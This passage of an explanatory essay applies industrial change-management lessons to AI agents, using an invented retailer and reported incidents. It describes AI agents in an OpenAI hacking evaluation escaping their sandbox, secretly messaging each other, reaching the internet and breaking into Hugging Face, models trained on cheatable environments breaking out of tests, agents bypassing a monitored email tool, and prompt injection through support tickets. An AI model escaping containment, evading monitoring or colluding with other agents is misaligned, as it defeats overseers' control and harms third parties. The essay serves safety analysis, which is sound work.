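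A company that attaches a monitor to a finished model avoids most of this, because the alarms do not change the model. A weaker version of the effect can still occur if an engineer keeps rewriting the agent's instructions until the alarms stop, because the final instructions may lead the agent to do the same things in a form the monitor doesn't recognise.

### Comparing the risk with and without the safeguard

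None of these cases shows that the safeguard should have been left out, because leaving it out has risks too. The BEA accepted that the cockpit door had contributed to the Germanwings crash but did not recommend changing it. FlightGlobal, an aviation news outlet, reports that the investigators considered an attack from outside the greater threat. According to Euronews (2016), they also argued that no system could protect against threats from both sides of the door. A 2012 JetBlue flight from New York illustrates their point. The captain became incoherent, left the cockpit and later tried to get back in with his code, but passengers restrained him outside while the first officer landed the plane.

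A safeguard improves safety only if it lowers total risk. The risk from a hazard is roughly the chance that it leads to a loss multiplied by the size of the loss. Without the safeguard, the total is the risk from the original hazard. With it, the total is what remains of that risk plus the risk from every hazard the safeguard creates. Williams's checklist mostly covered the valves, but to estimate the total with the safeguard, a team has to analyse the safeguard as part of the system, including the people who use it and the equipment it affects.

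Such estimates are easy to get wrong. Investigators can count the people who died behind a locked cockpit door, but not the hijackings the door deterred. How often people use a feature is also a poor guide, because a single misuse of a rarely used feature can contribute to a very large loss. The European Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) examined the manual lock that backs up the door's automatic system. FlightGlobal quotes EASA's admission that the risk of misuse from inside "was not fully assessed", and cites data from ten airlines showing that crews used the lock about once in 250,000 flights. EASA saw no need for immediate changes.

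EASA handled another safeguard more carefully. Three days after the Germanwings crash, it recommended that airlines keep at least two authorised people in the cockpit at all times. According to the BEA, an EASA task force then looked at the risks of the rule itself, such as giving other people access to the cockpit. Many airlines had used the rule for years without reporting a problem. The task force recommended keeping it, adding measures such as crew training, and evaluating its benefits after a year.

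The safeguards that obstructed Hugging Face need the same treatment. Removing them would help investigators, but also attackers who use the same models. But attackers can already switch to open-weight models, as Hugging Face did. ThreatDown, which sells security products, told SecureWorld that it had found more than 6,000 models on Hugging Face labelled as free of safeguards, with 22 million downloads in 30 days. Downloads do not measure attacks. Still, if attackers can easily switch models, the safeguards prevent less harm than the number of blocked requests suggests.

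### The retailer's block on delete commands

The retailer's proposal to block delete commands only removes an ability from the agent, but it could still break tasks that depend on deletions. The people at the meeting should first ask who needs them. For example, if the agent's script for the finance team's weekly report deletes last week's rows from a table before writing new ones, the block would leave the old rows in place and the report would count those sales twice. Customers' requests to erase personal data also require deletions, but they are rarer and might not come up until months after the change.

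The block could also weaken an existing check. If the finance team compares each morning's order count with the previous day's, the comparison might reveal a deleted order but not one the agent has marked as cancelled, because that row is still there. If the manager again tells the agent to remove duplicates, the block makes the task impossible as stated, so the agent may cancel the duplicates, overwrite them or copy the other orders into a new table. The manager can reduce this risk by asking only for a list of suspected duplicates.

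Suppose, using invented figures, that without the block the agent would wrongly delete 20 valid orders a year at a cost of $50 each, or $1,000 in total. With the block, it stops and asks for help in half of these cases and cancels the order in the other half. The ten wrongly cancelled orders cost $40 each, or $400 in total, because staff notice the mistake later but can reinstate the record. If the faulty finance report costs another $900 a year, the total with the block is $1,300, and the retailer is worse off. If an engineer first rewrites the finance script so that it no longer needs to delete anything, the total falls to $400 plus the engineer's time, and the block is probably worth having.

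The retailer can find out what the finance script does by reading it. The number of cancelled orders is much harder to estimate, because the figure of ten depends on the assumption that an agent unable to delete an order will either ask for help or cancel it.

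## What does pressure to keep operating do to the analysis?

Reading the finance script might take the retailer's engineer an afternoon, and estimating the number of cancelled orders would take longer. Until the engineer finishes, the agent either stands idle while tickets pile up overnight or keeps working with the same access and the same faulty rule. Nobody at the meeting wants either to last long. In several well-known accidents, people under this kind of pressure unknowingly asked a narrower question than they should have, without ever deciding to ignore safety.

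### Rasmussen's model of drift

Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, describes everyday work as movement within three boundaries. The organisation fails economically if it crosses the first, staff have more work than they will accept if it crosses the second, and the work is no longer safe if it crosses the third.

Rules leave some freedom in how to do a job, so people keep trying small variations, which Rasmussen compares to the random motion of gas molecules. But managers steadily push for lower costs and workers steadily look for ways to save effort. Both pressures tend to move the work towards the limit of safety.

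The drift is hard to notice because a hazardous plant usually has several safeguards against the same accident, so when one lapses, the others hold and nothing visible happens. Someone can skip a check for months and see only the time saved. Whether skipping it is safe depends on what other departments are doing, which that person may not know. Rasmussen's example is the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge in 1987. Different people had made decisions about its loading, passenger numbers, schedule and docking procedure. Each was trying to save money or time in their own area, and none could see the combined effect.

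The same thing could happen at the retailer. Suppose it now requires a supervisor to approve every change the agent makes to the order table. Reviewing 200 changes a day at two minutes each takes nearly seven hours, so the supervisor starts approving them in batches. On most days this does no harm, because most changes are correct and staff can undo the rest using the nightly backup. Then an engineer who believes the supervisor checks every change cuts the backup to once a week to save storage. Both shortcuts look reasonable to the people taking them, but together they remove most of the protection.

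Rasmussen doubts two common remedies, wider safety margins and safety campaigns. People tend to use up the extra margin, and campaigns can counter the pressure only while they continue. He prefers to make the limit visible to the people working near it and let them learn to handle it. The retailer could, for example, show the supervisor how many changes they approved in under five seconds.

Much of Rasmussen's evidence comes from accident investigations. These can't show how many organisations under similar pressure drifted and then corrected themselves, so the model is more useful for deciding where to look than for predicting an accident.

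### Vaughan on the Challenger launch

The sociologist Diane Vaughan reached a related idea by studying the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped past a rubber seal in a booster rocket. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), Vaughan traced how engineers had dealt with damage to these seals on earlier flights. The design did not allow for any damage, so the first eroded seal was a surprise. The engineers studied it, concluded that a margin of safety remained, and accepted the risk. They then judged further damage against what they had already accepted, and eventually came to see eroded seals as normal. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance.

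The night before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters advised against flying in the cold, and their managers overruled them. Vaughan argued that the managers largely followed the rules rather than knowingly gambling to keep to the schedule, and that years of production pressure had already shaped what they regarded as an acceptable risk.

The problem she describes is harder for management of change to deal with than the one Rasmussen describes. A company can catch people who skip a review, but here the engineers did the reviews, and each review started from the conclusion of the last. A partial defence is to compare every deviation with the original design limit, even if people have since accepted similar ones. If an agent has twice read files outside its assigned folder without causing harm, the third time should still count as a breach.

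### Flixborough, 1974

The temporary pipe at Flixborough shows how a hurried repair can go wrong. *The Flixborough disaster* (Department of Employment, 1975), the report of the official court of inquiry, describes the events. Nypro's plant made a raw material for nylon in a process that involved heating cyclohexane, a liquid comparable to petrol, to 155°C under pressure and passing it through six reactors in a row.

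On the evening of 27 March 1974, staff found cyclohexane leaking from the fifth reactor and agreed to shut the plant down. The next morning, the manager of that area found a crack about six feet long. At a meeting the same day, managers and engineers decided to remove the reactor, connect the fourth directly to the sixth with a bypass pipe, and restart. Only one person there, an engineer named Blackman, was seriously concerned about restarting before anyone had found the cause of the crack or inspected the other five reactors. The plant was running again by 4 a.m. on 1 April.

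The crack came from an earlier quick fix. Staff had sprayed small leaks with cooling water, and nitrates in the water caused the steel to crack. Mundy (2024), in *How Management of Change Failures Contributed to the Disaster*, questions whether a review would have caught this. He suggests the review might have needed both a chemist who understood the water and an engineer who understood corrosion.

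The bypass had to join two 28-inch openings, but the largest suitable pipe on site was 20 inches wide. The reactors stood at different heights, so the pipe needed two bends, and it had flexible steel bellows at each end. Engineers checked that a straight pipe of this width could carry the flow and withstand the pressure, but nobody did the calculation for a bent one. At working pressure, a force of about 38 tonnes pushed on the bellows and tended to buckle the pipe. Nobody consulted the bellows manufacturer's guide, which explained that such an arrangement needed proper support. The only drawing was in chalk on the workshop floor. Blackman sketched a suitable support, but nobody built it and he did not insist.

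The test was also too narrow. Staff checked only for leaks, at about 9 bar, but the plant's safety valves opened at about 11 bar. The relevant British standard called for a strength test above 11 bar. The court thought such a test would almost certainly have broken the bypass and so prevented the disaster. According to The Chemical Engineer's *Flixborough 50 Years On*, the bellows were highly likely to fail at 10.3 to 10.4 bar. The safety valves still worked, but they could no longer protect this part of the plant because the bellows might fail before the valves opened.

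The bypass also made an ordinary habit dangerous. During start-up, at least one operator used to let the pressure rise slightly above normal before venting gas to lower it. This was harmless in the original plant, but nobody knew the bypass was weak, so nobody could warn the operators. When they restarted the plant on 1 June after another repair, they were short of nitrogen, and venting used some of it up. HSE's *Flixborough (Nypro UK) Explosion 1st June 1974*, a summary by Britain's workplace safety regulator, notes that this shortage would tend to discourage venting. At 4.53 p.m. a cloud of escaped vapour exploded, killing 28 people. Eighteen of them were in the control room, where the explosion also destroyed the records, so the court could not establish exactly what happened during the last shift.

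The bypass had held for two months. People often walked past it, and one noticed that it seemed to lift slightly off its supports under pressure, but nobody saw this as a warning. There were no repeated reviews like those Vaughan described, but two months without trouble probably made the pipe easier to trust.

The court found that nobody had knowingly taken a risk with the workers' safety. But it had no doubt that the desire to resume production led people to overlook the danger of restarting without inspecting the other reactors, and was largely why they treated the bypass as a routine plumbing job. The court thought the decision to restart was only indirectly linked to the disaster. Inspecting the other reactors would have kept the plant shut for several days, and in that time the engineers would probably have found at least some of the problems with the pipe.

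Rasmussen cites Flixborough as an example of drift under commercial pressure rather than a coincidence of independent errors. The court blamed a coincidence of unlikely errors that was very unlikely to happen again. Rasmussen has the better argument, because the court itself traced two of the main errors to the same desire to restart production, and errors with a common cause are much more likely to occur together than independent ones.

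But gradual drift describes the engineering department better than it describes the bypass, which took only days to design and install. Nypro knew the department was weak and had asked for outside advice on reorganising it. Then the works engineer left, and the company had not replaced him by the time of the disaster. The man who coordinated the department in the meantime had mostly electrical experience, and the court considered him unqualified for the role.

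### How often companies neglect change procedures

Writing about rules in general, Rasmussen says that people never follow them to the letter, and cites studies showing that operators modify their instructions even in nuclear plants. On change procedures specifically, Mundy, who leads a team of process engineers at bp, writes that temporary equipment such as hoses and portable pumps has led to many accidents since Flixborough. Companies also often fail to apply the procedures to changes of staff, such as the works engineer's departure.

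These are a practitioner's observations and don't provide a rate, but a company can measure its own. Mundy recommends counting the temporary changes in place, the ones past their due date, and the permanent changes with work still unfinished six months after they took effect. If the number of overdue temporary changes rises every month, managers can see that short-term arrangements are becoming permanent. Tracking these counts is one way to make Rasmussen's boundary visible.

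### OpenAI, May to July 2026

The Hugging Face intrusion followed about two months of warning signs at OpenAI. The company says in its technical report that, in hindsight, some of these signs could have led to an earlier response. The table covers the main events, many of which took place in OpenAI's internal store of software packages.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI's staff did |
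|---|---|---|
| 8 to 26 May | Tried to get out through the package store, left each other messages in it, and by 26 May used it to reach the internet | An internal team noticed messages and forbidden internet access around 26 May |
| 26 and 27 June | Gained administrator rights over the store during an ExploitGym run; scanned the internal network | Investigated an alert on 27 June and traced the activity to ExploitGym; on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
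| 4 to 6 July | Used the store so heavily that it became unavailable late on 4 July | Discovered the break-in, took the store offline, rebuilt it and blocked the known routes |
| 7 July | | Resumed cybersecurity evaluations |
| 8 July | Reached the internet again through the rebuilt store, by a different route, and started a new message board | |
| 11 to 13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | |
| 19 and 20 July | Broke into more of OpenAI's own infrastructure | Received an alert, stopped ExploitGym and found the link to Hugging Face |

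The alert of 27 June was correct, and responders found that agents were using the store as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. OpenAI doesn't explain why the on-call staff thought the run could continue. They may have assumed the hacking was part of the test, since ExploitGym tests hacking. If so, they explained the alert without asking whether the activity was safe.

Information also failed to reach the people who needed it. Staff had seen the message board in May and again in June, but according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents were not aware of its existence or its importance in early July. The Flixborough court had recommended better feedback from the bottom of a company to the top, so that managers would know whether staff were following instructions and how much work each person had.

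OpenAI's responders fixed the problems they had found. They removed a shared credential from new research workloads, blocked the vulnerable parts of the store and restricted the requests that agents could make. The company's timeline lists three failed attempts on 6 July to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt store. The repairs worked against the known routes, and someone who saw those failures could reasonably have concluded that the repairs were sufficient. But agents reached the internet at 00:06 UTC on 8 July, within about a day of the evaluations resuming.

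The delay since May had also affected the agents themselves. Unlike a chemical plant, a model can learn to exploit a fault left uncorrected in its training environment. OpenAI had trained its research model while agents could use the message board and get unintended internet access. When the company later reviewed one training run that contributed to this model, it found that the rate of unauthorised communication had stayed roughly constant, but the more serious kind, such as sharing data with other agents, had risen sharply.

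OpenAI does not say why it restarted on 7 July. Like Flixborough, it restarted within days, after dealing with the damage it could see. This suggests the same pressure but does not establish it. The staff may have believed that their repairs were sufficient, and the leaders may have decided to restart without knowing about the message board. OpenAI's repairs left the new route open but, unlike the bypass, are not known to have created it. The company describes the vulnerability as previously unknown.

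### Anthropic's training environments

Anthropic says that by spring 2026 it was producing reinforcement learning environments, the scored tasks on which it trains models, faster than it could check them. Automated monitors flagged suspicious environments, but a person had to judge each flag, and staff could not remove cheating and configuration errors as quickly as they appeared.

During the month-long freeze that began in April, Anthropic rebuilt the underlying software and the review process, and asked the people responsible for each environment to test it and fix any faults. It also flagged more than 10% of the environments being used for training because of problems ranging from tasks that a model could cheat on to broken tasks and configuration errors. Each flagged environment had to be fixed and pass a new certification before it could be used in another training run.

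The 10% figure is hard to interpret, because Anthropic doesn't say how many of the faults were serious. The remaining environments were not necessarily sound either. Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed valid flags as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. It gives no dates for these dismissals, so they can't be tied to the spring backlog. But a long queue creates a risk of such dismissals, because a reviewer can clear a flag quickly by calling it a false alarm, while confirming it creates work for somebody else.

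Anthropic also tested whether such flaws matter by training a model on 80 real environments that models had cheated on or that reviewers had found open to cheating. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems. The same model before this training, and several of the company's public models, did not misbehave to the same degree. The comparison with the earlier version is good evidence that the flawed environments caused the change, but it doesn't show how much harm they would do if mixed with thousands of sound ones.

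Even the freeze didn't cover everything. Anthropic says its security work that spring missed evaluations, especially those run by other companies. The three intrusions it disclosed in July happened in an outside evaluator's environment, where somebody had left internet access open by mistake.

### Authority to stop, and a duty to use it

At Flixborough, nobody on site had both the engineering knowledge and the authority to keep the plant shut. The court thought that a qualified works engineer with enough status would have insisted on an inspection. But authority alone might not have been enough. Hughes, an engineer at another company, was available to advise the staff and later told the court that he would have wanted the inspection, but nobody had asked him. More authority might not have changed OpenAI's decision on 27 June either, because the on-call staff considered the matter and advised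 against stopping.

Monitors read the reasoning of OpenAI's agents, and their most severe alerts page staff at any hour. Under a new rule, OpenAI expects its safety, security and research teams to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The responders can also end an experiment themselves, and OpenAI is working on a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody responds.

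This changes the question a tired responder has to answer. On 27 June, staff could let the run continue because they saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, they would have needed to show that the alert was false, which it wasn't. On 19 July, OpenAI's security tool raised an alert at 12:03 (UTC), but responders didn't begin stopping the evaluation until 17:37. In the meantime, agents read 956 entries in OpenAI's store of keys and other secrets. A pause at 12:33 would probably have prevented this, although OpenAI applies the rule to a different kind of monitor from the one that raised this alert.

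OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before agents broke into Hugging Face. The company made this estimate when it already knew what to look for. The estimate also covers only detection, which does not guarantee that staff will stop the activity. On 27 June, they received a valid alert and still let it continue.

The phrase "false positive" is the weak point, because staff who want a run to finish could apply it to any alert they can explain, much as Anthropic's reviewers applied it to flawed environments. The pressure grows if most pauses turn out to be unnecessary. Anthropic is tightening its criteria for dismissing flags. It would also help to record the reason for every dismissal and have someone from another team check a sample. The retailer could use a simpler rule under which anyone in support may suspend the agent without getting into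 trouble, but only a named manager may turn it back on.

OpenAI also plans to specify who may pause activity and who may approve restarting it. The Flixborough court went further, recommending that plants be designed and run so that managers rarely have to make critical decisions such as a shutdown, and face as few conflicting priorities as possible when they do. A company can make part of the decision to pause before anyone is waiting for the agent's results, by agreeing on what will trigger it.

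### Exit criteria and expiry dates

Exit criteria, the conditions people must meet before returning to normal work, are most useful if written before the pause, because every day of lost service makes a weaker standard look more reasonable. Anthropic used them in spring 2026, when it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and paused most new product features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its previous work, and most had done so by early summer. Anthropic doesn't publish the criteria, so outsiders can't judge how strict they were. It also doesn't say that it used them to decide when to end the freeze on training environments. That decision relied on the certification of individual environments.

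Criteria written at the start of an investigation can also miss the real hazard. If OpenAI had decided on 5 July to restart once agents could no longer use the known routes, it would have met that criterion and still been exposed. A sensible rule lets investigators add conditions as they learn more, but requires approval from someone outside the team to remove one.

Expiry dates guard against temporary fixes staying in place too long, but the Flixborough bypass failed after only two months. An expiry date would have helped only if it had fallen within those two months or had prompted somebody to review the design. Mundy's count of overdue changes has the same limit, because it doesn't show whether a fix was unsafe from the first day.

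When an agent's temporary access reaches its expiry date, it should end automatically, but a temporary restriction should stay in place until somebody decides whether to lift it. For example, the retailer might give the agent write access to fix an urgent problem, and that access should end on the date set. If the retailer has temporarily blocked the agent from sending email outside the company, the date should prompt a review of the block. Letting the block expire automatically would restore the danger on a date somebody chose before the analysis.

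### When waiting is the greater danger

A careful analysis can also leave people exposed to a known hazard. Mundy warns that an inefficient change procedure can delay safety improvements or encourage people to bypass the procedure. An emergency procedure is quicker, but he adds that it needs sufficiently competent people on duty at all times, and many plants lack full engineering support at night and at weekends.

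An interim restriction can reduce the conflict between speed and care. The organisation immediately removes access to the most dangerous functions, keeps running whatever it safely can, and then analyses the permanent change. On 20 July, OpenAI initially cut off outbound network access for all its research workloads that ran in containers, without waiting to find every route the agents could use. A broad restriction requires less knowledge than a precise repair, but it usually disrupts more work, so people will want to lift it early.

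How urgently an organisation needs a restriction depends on how much it could lose while waiting. In the earlier invented figures, the agent's wrongful deletions cost the retailer $1,000 a year, or about $20 a week. A three-week analysis would allow about $60 more in losses, so there is little reason to rush a block on delete commands when it might break the finance report. But the agent can also email the whole order table to an outside address. Even if such an email is very unlikely, it could expose every customer's data, and the retailer couldn't retrieve it. It makes sense to restrict outside email that afternoon, perhaps to replies to customers with open tickets, even though the incident was about deletions.

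Someone should still check quickly who relies on the agent's email. If the agent sends delivery warnings to a courier, for example, an employee may have to send them by hand for a few weeks.

### Controls that are added to be seen

After a public incident, managers also have to show customers, journalists and regulators that they have done something, which favours controls that are easy to announce. Most customers would notice a new approval button but not narrower database permissions. Outsiders rarely learn why a company chose a control, so it is hard to know how often companies choose one for its appearance.

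The speed and publicity of a new control are poor evidence that it is only for show. EASA's two-person cockpit rule came within days of the Germanwings crash, and its task force later supported it. Replit announced a separate development database and a planning mode together, but only the separate database stops the agent from deleting live data directly.

The retailer can test a proposed control on a copy of the order database, using the same instruction and the script that caused the incident. If the script still deletes the valid orders, the control doesn't address that failure, even if it would look good in an announcement. Passing the test is only weak evidence that a control is adequate, since even the block on delete commands would pass.

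A control that is visible but ineffective can also do harm, because it takes up engineers' time and may persuade people that they no longer need to investigate. The retailer's supervisor approves 200 changes a day in batches, but the company's records would show human oversight of every change.

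## Why can an agent's reachable actions not be fully listed?

If the retailer could list everything the agent could do, it could check each control against the list to tell useful controls from showy ones. There are three possible reasons it can't complete such a list, and people often confuse them: nobody has done the work, there are too many actions to write down even though their limits are known, or nobody knows the limits. The retailer needs to find out which reason applies, because more work can fully solve only the first problem.

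### Missing inventories, large numbers and unknown limits

Much of what the retailer doesn't know about the agent's possible actions is already recorded. An engineer can query the database for the tables the agent's account may change, check the harness's settings for its tools, search the container for passwords, and test which network addresses respond. This might take a few days, and the retailer can't reasonably call the agent's actions unknowable until someone has done it.

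The number of possible action sequences is harder to deal with. Suppose the retailer replaces the agent's shell with ten tools, such as one that reads a ticket and one that flags a suspected duplicate order. If a task takes twenty steps and the agent can use any tool at each step, there are 10²⁰ possible sequences. A computer that checked a billion of them every second would need about 3,200 years. This counts only the choice of tool at each step. If each tool also took one of 100 order numbers as its argument, each step would offer 1,000 choices and the total would be 10⁶⁰.

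An engineer can still know some things about all 10²⁰ sequences without reading each one. If none of the ten tools can change an order, no sequence of them can either, provided no other program acts on what they write. The engineer can check each tool by reading its code.

This shortcut doesn't work for a shell, because a shell can run any program, so its description rules out almost nothing. Listing every possible script is also impractical. With 95 printable characters, there are about 10¹⁹⁸ possible scripts of exactly 100 characters, although most are gibberish. What the agent can do with a shell depends on what its environment allows, and perhaps nobody knows those limits.

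For example, the container is meant to keep the agent away from the rest of the server, but it may have an undiscovered flaw, as OpenAI's rebuilt package store did. An engineer may also have left a password in an old script.

Connections can also be indirect. The retailer's agent has no access to the payment system, but it could still issue a refund if it can edit a finance script that runs every night under an account that does have access. It would only have to add a line to that script. The earlier table listed a refund as unreachable because the agent has no access of its own. OpenAI's package store gave its agents a similar indirect connection to the internet.

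The engineer can find many such routes, but failing to find more doesn't prove that none are left. A HAZOP team can finish its study because a plant has a finite set of parts, but the retailer's team can't be sure it has found every part of its own system.

### Harm from steps that are each allowed

Even a complete list of single actions would not be enough, because harm can come from a sequence of actions, as with the database read followed by an outside email. Kaptein and colleagues give another scenario, in which someone hides instructions in a support ticket. The agent is allowed to read tickets and answer questions about accounts, but if it reads this ticket and follows the instructions, it can disclose a customer's data to a stranger.

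They also describe two agents at a financial firm that separates its advisers from its traders so that confidential information about deals doesn't influence trading. The advisers' agent reads about a pending deal and then delegates a task to the traders' agent, whose reply may contain information that the advisers' agent should not hold together with the deal data. Each agent stays within its permissions, and somebody who checked only one agent's log would find nothing wrong.

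Ordinary access control usually can't prevent this, because it checks who is acting and what type of action it is, but not what happened earlier. It can block every sequence that includes an outside email by forbidding outside email entirely, but it can't forbid outside email only after the agent has read customer data. The retailer's ten tools give ten single actions but 100 ordered pairs and 1,000 ordered triples, and approving the ten doesn't show that every combination is safe. A control that tracks earlier steps can stop some harmful combinations, but only those that someone has anticipated.

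Harm can also build up through repetition. An agent allowed to give an unhappy customer a $20 credit could give the same customer fifty of them, for a total of $1,000, with each credit within the limit.

Two of the paper's three authors work for Kyvvu, a company that sells software for checking agents' steps in this way, so they have an interest in finding other controls insufficient. Their examples show that harm can come from a sequence of steps, but not how often it does. They also acknowledge that if an agent writes a script and runs it as one step, a check on steps can't detect a violation inside the script. At the retailer, such a script deleted the valid orders.

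### What Rice's theorem rules out

The retailer might therefore want a program that reads each script before it runs and determines whether the script will ever delete an order. No such program can be right about every script. This follows from a more general theorem. *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems* (Rice, 1953) proves that if some programs have a property of behaviour and others lack it, no general method can correctly determine for every program whether it has that property.

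The theorem concerns what a program does, so it doesn't prevent a checker from finding the word "DELETE" in a script's text. In its usual form, it covers only the results a program returns. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) points out that a program can do harm without returning a result, and proves a version of the theorem for sequences of actions. *Intent-Driven Computing* (2026) gives an example that would suit a retailer: whether an agent "stays within its refund limit".

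In the 1930s, Alan Turing proved that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. For any calculation, one can write a script that runs it and then deletes order 1001, so the script deletes the order only if the calculation stops. A checker that could determine whether any script deletes the order could therefore also determine whether any calculation stops, which Turing showed to be impossible.

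*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes a program that searches the even numbers above 2 for one that is not the sum of two primes, and performs a forbidden action only if it finds one. According to Goldbach's conjecture, no such number exists, but nobody has proved it. So nobody can currently certify that the program is safe, although it passes test runs of up to a million steps. Watching a program can prove that it breaks a rule, but can't rule out a violation at a later step.

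*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) shows that once a harness connects a fixed language model to a general-purpose computer, the resulting agent is no easier to analyse than an arbitrary program. This holds even though the model itself does a limited amount of computation for each piece of text it produces. The paper's example is an agent that has the computer run one program and, if that program finishes, run a dangerous one. To predict whether this agent will do harm, one must know whether the first program finishes.

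Some individual scripts can still be checked. Rice noted that special methods exist for particular functions, and an engineer can read a ten-line script and see that it only counts orders. A checker can also avoid approving any dangerous script by refusing everything it can't clear, but it will then refuse some harmless scripts.

Franco and Gershenson conclude that guardrails, allowlists and denylists can never be perfect. Some filters fail only by blocking useful work, such as one that stops every dangerous script by blocking all scripts.

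The theorem also doesn't give the probability of harm. Pérez-Acle simulated 2.2 million random programs and found that the difficulty is not typical and comes from programs built to cause it. This is only mildly reassuring, because an agent's scripts are not random programs, and someone may be trying to get a harmful one past the checker.

Real computers have limited time and memory, so the question is answerable in principle. If the retailer stops every script after an hour, a checker could run the script on a copy of the system for an hour and watch what it does. But Pérez-Acle proves that for some programs, no checker that is always right can be much faster than that. Franco and Gershenson reach a similar conclusion for agents with bounded memory and running time. Their version of the problem belongs to a class for which no known method stays fast as the problem grows.

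### Whether a right can leak

The refund that goes out through the finance script is an example of an older problem, whether somebody who lacks a right can acquire it through a series of permitted changes. *Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) represents an access-control system as a table with a row for each user or running program and a column for each file or other object. The cells contain rights such as "read" or "own". A fixed set of commands can change the table. One command might let a file's owner give somebody else the right to read it, and another might create a file and record its owner.

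A right leaks when a command puts it in a cell that didn't already contain it. Leaks aren't always bad, since sharing a file with a colleague is one. Harrison and colleagues therefore recommend removing everyone trusted to grant the right from the table before asking whether it can leak. At the retailer, an engineer would remove the manager who approves payment access and then ask whether any sequence of commands could still give the agent that access.

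They proved that no algorithm can answer this question for every system and every starting table. Although each command is simple and contains no loops, a long series of commands can imitate a computer, with each row standing for one position in its memory and the rights in that row standing for the symbol stored there. The commands can be arranged so that a certain right leaks only if the imitated computer reaches a chosen final state, and no algorithm can always predict whether it will. For at least one fixed set of commands, no algorithm gives the right answer for every starting table.

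The question can be answered for more restricted systems. An algorithm exists if each command makes only one change to the table, but the paper considers such systems unrealistic. In its model of Unix, even creating a file takes two changes. An algorithm also exists if no command can create new rows or columns, though it may take impractically long. In the same year, Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented a specific system for which the time needed grows only in proportion to the system's size, according to *Foundational Results*, a chapter in a computer security textbook.

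Tripunitara and Li (2006), in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, found and corrected two errors in the 1976 paper. One was in a proof about systems whose commands each make a single change, and the other was in an argument linking two versions of the question. The main theorem stands, and they showed it also holds for definitions of safety they consider more natural.

The retailer can still analyse its own accounts despite this result. If it has a dozen accounts and simple rules about who can grant what, an engineer may well be able to determine whether the agent could end up with payment access. Harrison and colleagues expected people who verify operating systems to work on individual or restricted cases in this way.

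However, the answer is reliable only if the table includes every account and the software enforces it correctly. It doesn't account for a forgotten password or an undiscovered flaw in the container. Rice's theorem likewise assumes that the checker has the whole program. Both results concern the difficulty of drawing conclusions from a complete description, but the retailer's more immediate problem is probably that its description is incomplete.

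### How the reachable set changes

A correct list can also go out of date without anyone changing a rule about what the agent may do. Here are some ways this could happen at the retailer:

| What changes | Example | What the agent can now do |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The vendor switches to a model that is better at finding software flaws | Get out of the container through a flaw that was there all along |
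| Tool | An engineer adds a web browser so that the agent can track parcels | Fill in forms on other websites |
| Credential | Somebody saves a payment-system key in a shared folder | Issue refunds |
| Document | A manual added to the help files contains a password that the warehouse system still accepts | Change stock records |
| Fellow agent | The purchasing department introduces an agent that accepts requests from other agents | Order goods from suppliers |

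The new model is the easiest of these changes to overlook, because the tools and permissions stay the same. A specification that only requires the model to accept the same inputs and produce the same kind of tool calls sets no upper limit on its abilities, which partly determine what the agent can reach. Under such a specification, a more capable model might seem to qualify as a replacement in kind, exempt from review. Reid and colleagues report that agents' abilities have been rising rapidly since late 2024, especially in software engineering. Additions to the surrounding software, such as a memory or planning module that improves the model's performance, can have a similar effect to a new model.

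A document can also make a harmful action more likely without making any new action possible. Hidden instructions in a ticket don't give the agent new access, whereas a working password does. The retailer could remove that access by changing the password, but the agent might still follow the instructions.

An agent can also change which actions it can reach. Kaptein and colleagues give the example of an agent that writes a small program to send email directly, bypassing the email tool that the company monitors. When the retailer adds a second agent, approving each one separately is not enough, because Franco and Gershenson show that agents that are safe on their own can be unsafe together. The set of reachable actions can also shrink, for example when a password expires or someone fixes a flaw, so any list of them needs a date.

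### The comparison with staff and ordinary software

It may seem unfair to demand a complete list of an agent's possible actions, since companies manage employees and ordinary software without one. A bookkeeper could steal from the company in more ways than anyone could write down. Ordinary software has undiscovered flaws, and Rice's theorem applies to programs whether a person or an agent wrote them.

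The objection is right that controls can work without a full list of possible actions. Employers limit how much a bookkeeper can spend, require a second signature on large payments and audit the accounts, all without having to foresee every possible theft. The lack of a list is therefore not enough reason to ban an agent. But controls on staff also depend on facts about people that may not hold for agents.

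Speed is one difference between an agent and an employee. An employee who wrongly deletes one order a minute will have deleted 120 if a colleague notices after two hours. In the same time, an agent's script that deletes 100 a second could delete 720,000. Employees can run scripts too, so this is partly a difference between manual and automated work. But the agent writes and runs scripts as a normal part of its job, often when nobody is there to read them.

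Twenty copies of one model given the same instruction are more likely than twenty support workers to all misunderstand "duplicate order" in the same way. Another copy that checks their work may share the mistake, so it is a poor substitute for approval by a second person. However, a correction to the shared instructions reaches every copy at once, while retraining twenty people takes longer.

A bookkeeper knows that stealing can cost them their job and send them to prison. An agent has no job or property to lose, so the law can't deter it in the same way. The people and companies that build and operate it are responsible for what it does, as they are with ordinary software. An employer that relies partly on staff fearing the consequences needs some other protection when it uses agents.

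Agents are also less predictable than staff or ordinary software. Managers have long experience of how people make mistakes, but Reid and colleagues observe that language models can be unreliable in ways that people are not. Models may invent answers, lose track of long tasks, respond differently to small changes in wording and misstate how confident they are, and researchers still find these failures hard to characterise. A manager who sees a new employee handle a difficult complaint well can reasonably expect them to handle an easy one, but this inference is weaker for a model whose abilities are uneven.

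An agent with a shell writes new code while it works, so engineers cannot review all of its code before release, as they can with ordinary software. Ordinary software also usually gives the same result for the same input and data, which lets a tester reproduce a failure.

The comparison works best for an agent with a few narrow tools whose work a person checks, such as one that drafts replies for support staff to send. It is much weaker for an agent with a shell, broad credentials and many copies running at once. If the retailer wouldn't leave a new temporary worker alone all night with write access to every order, it has at least as much reason not to give an agent that access unsupervised.

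## How can hazards be analysed without a complete list of actions?

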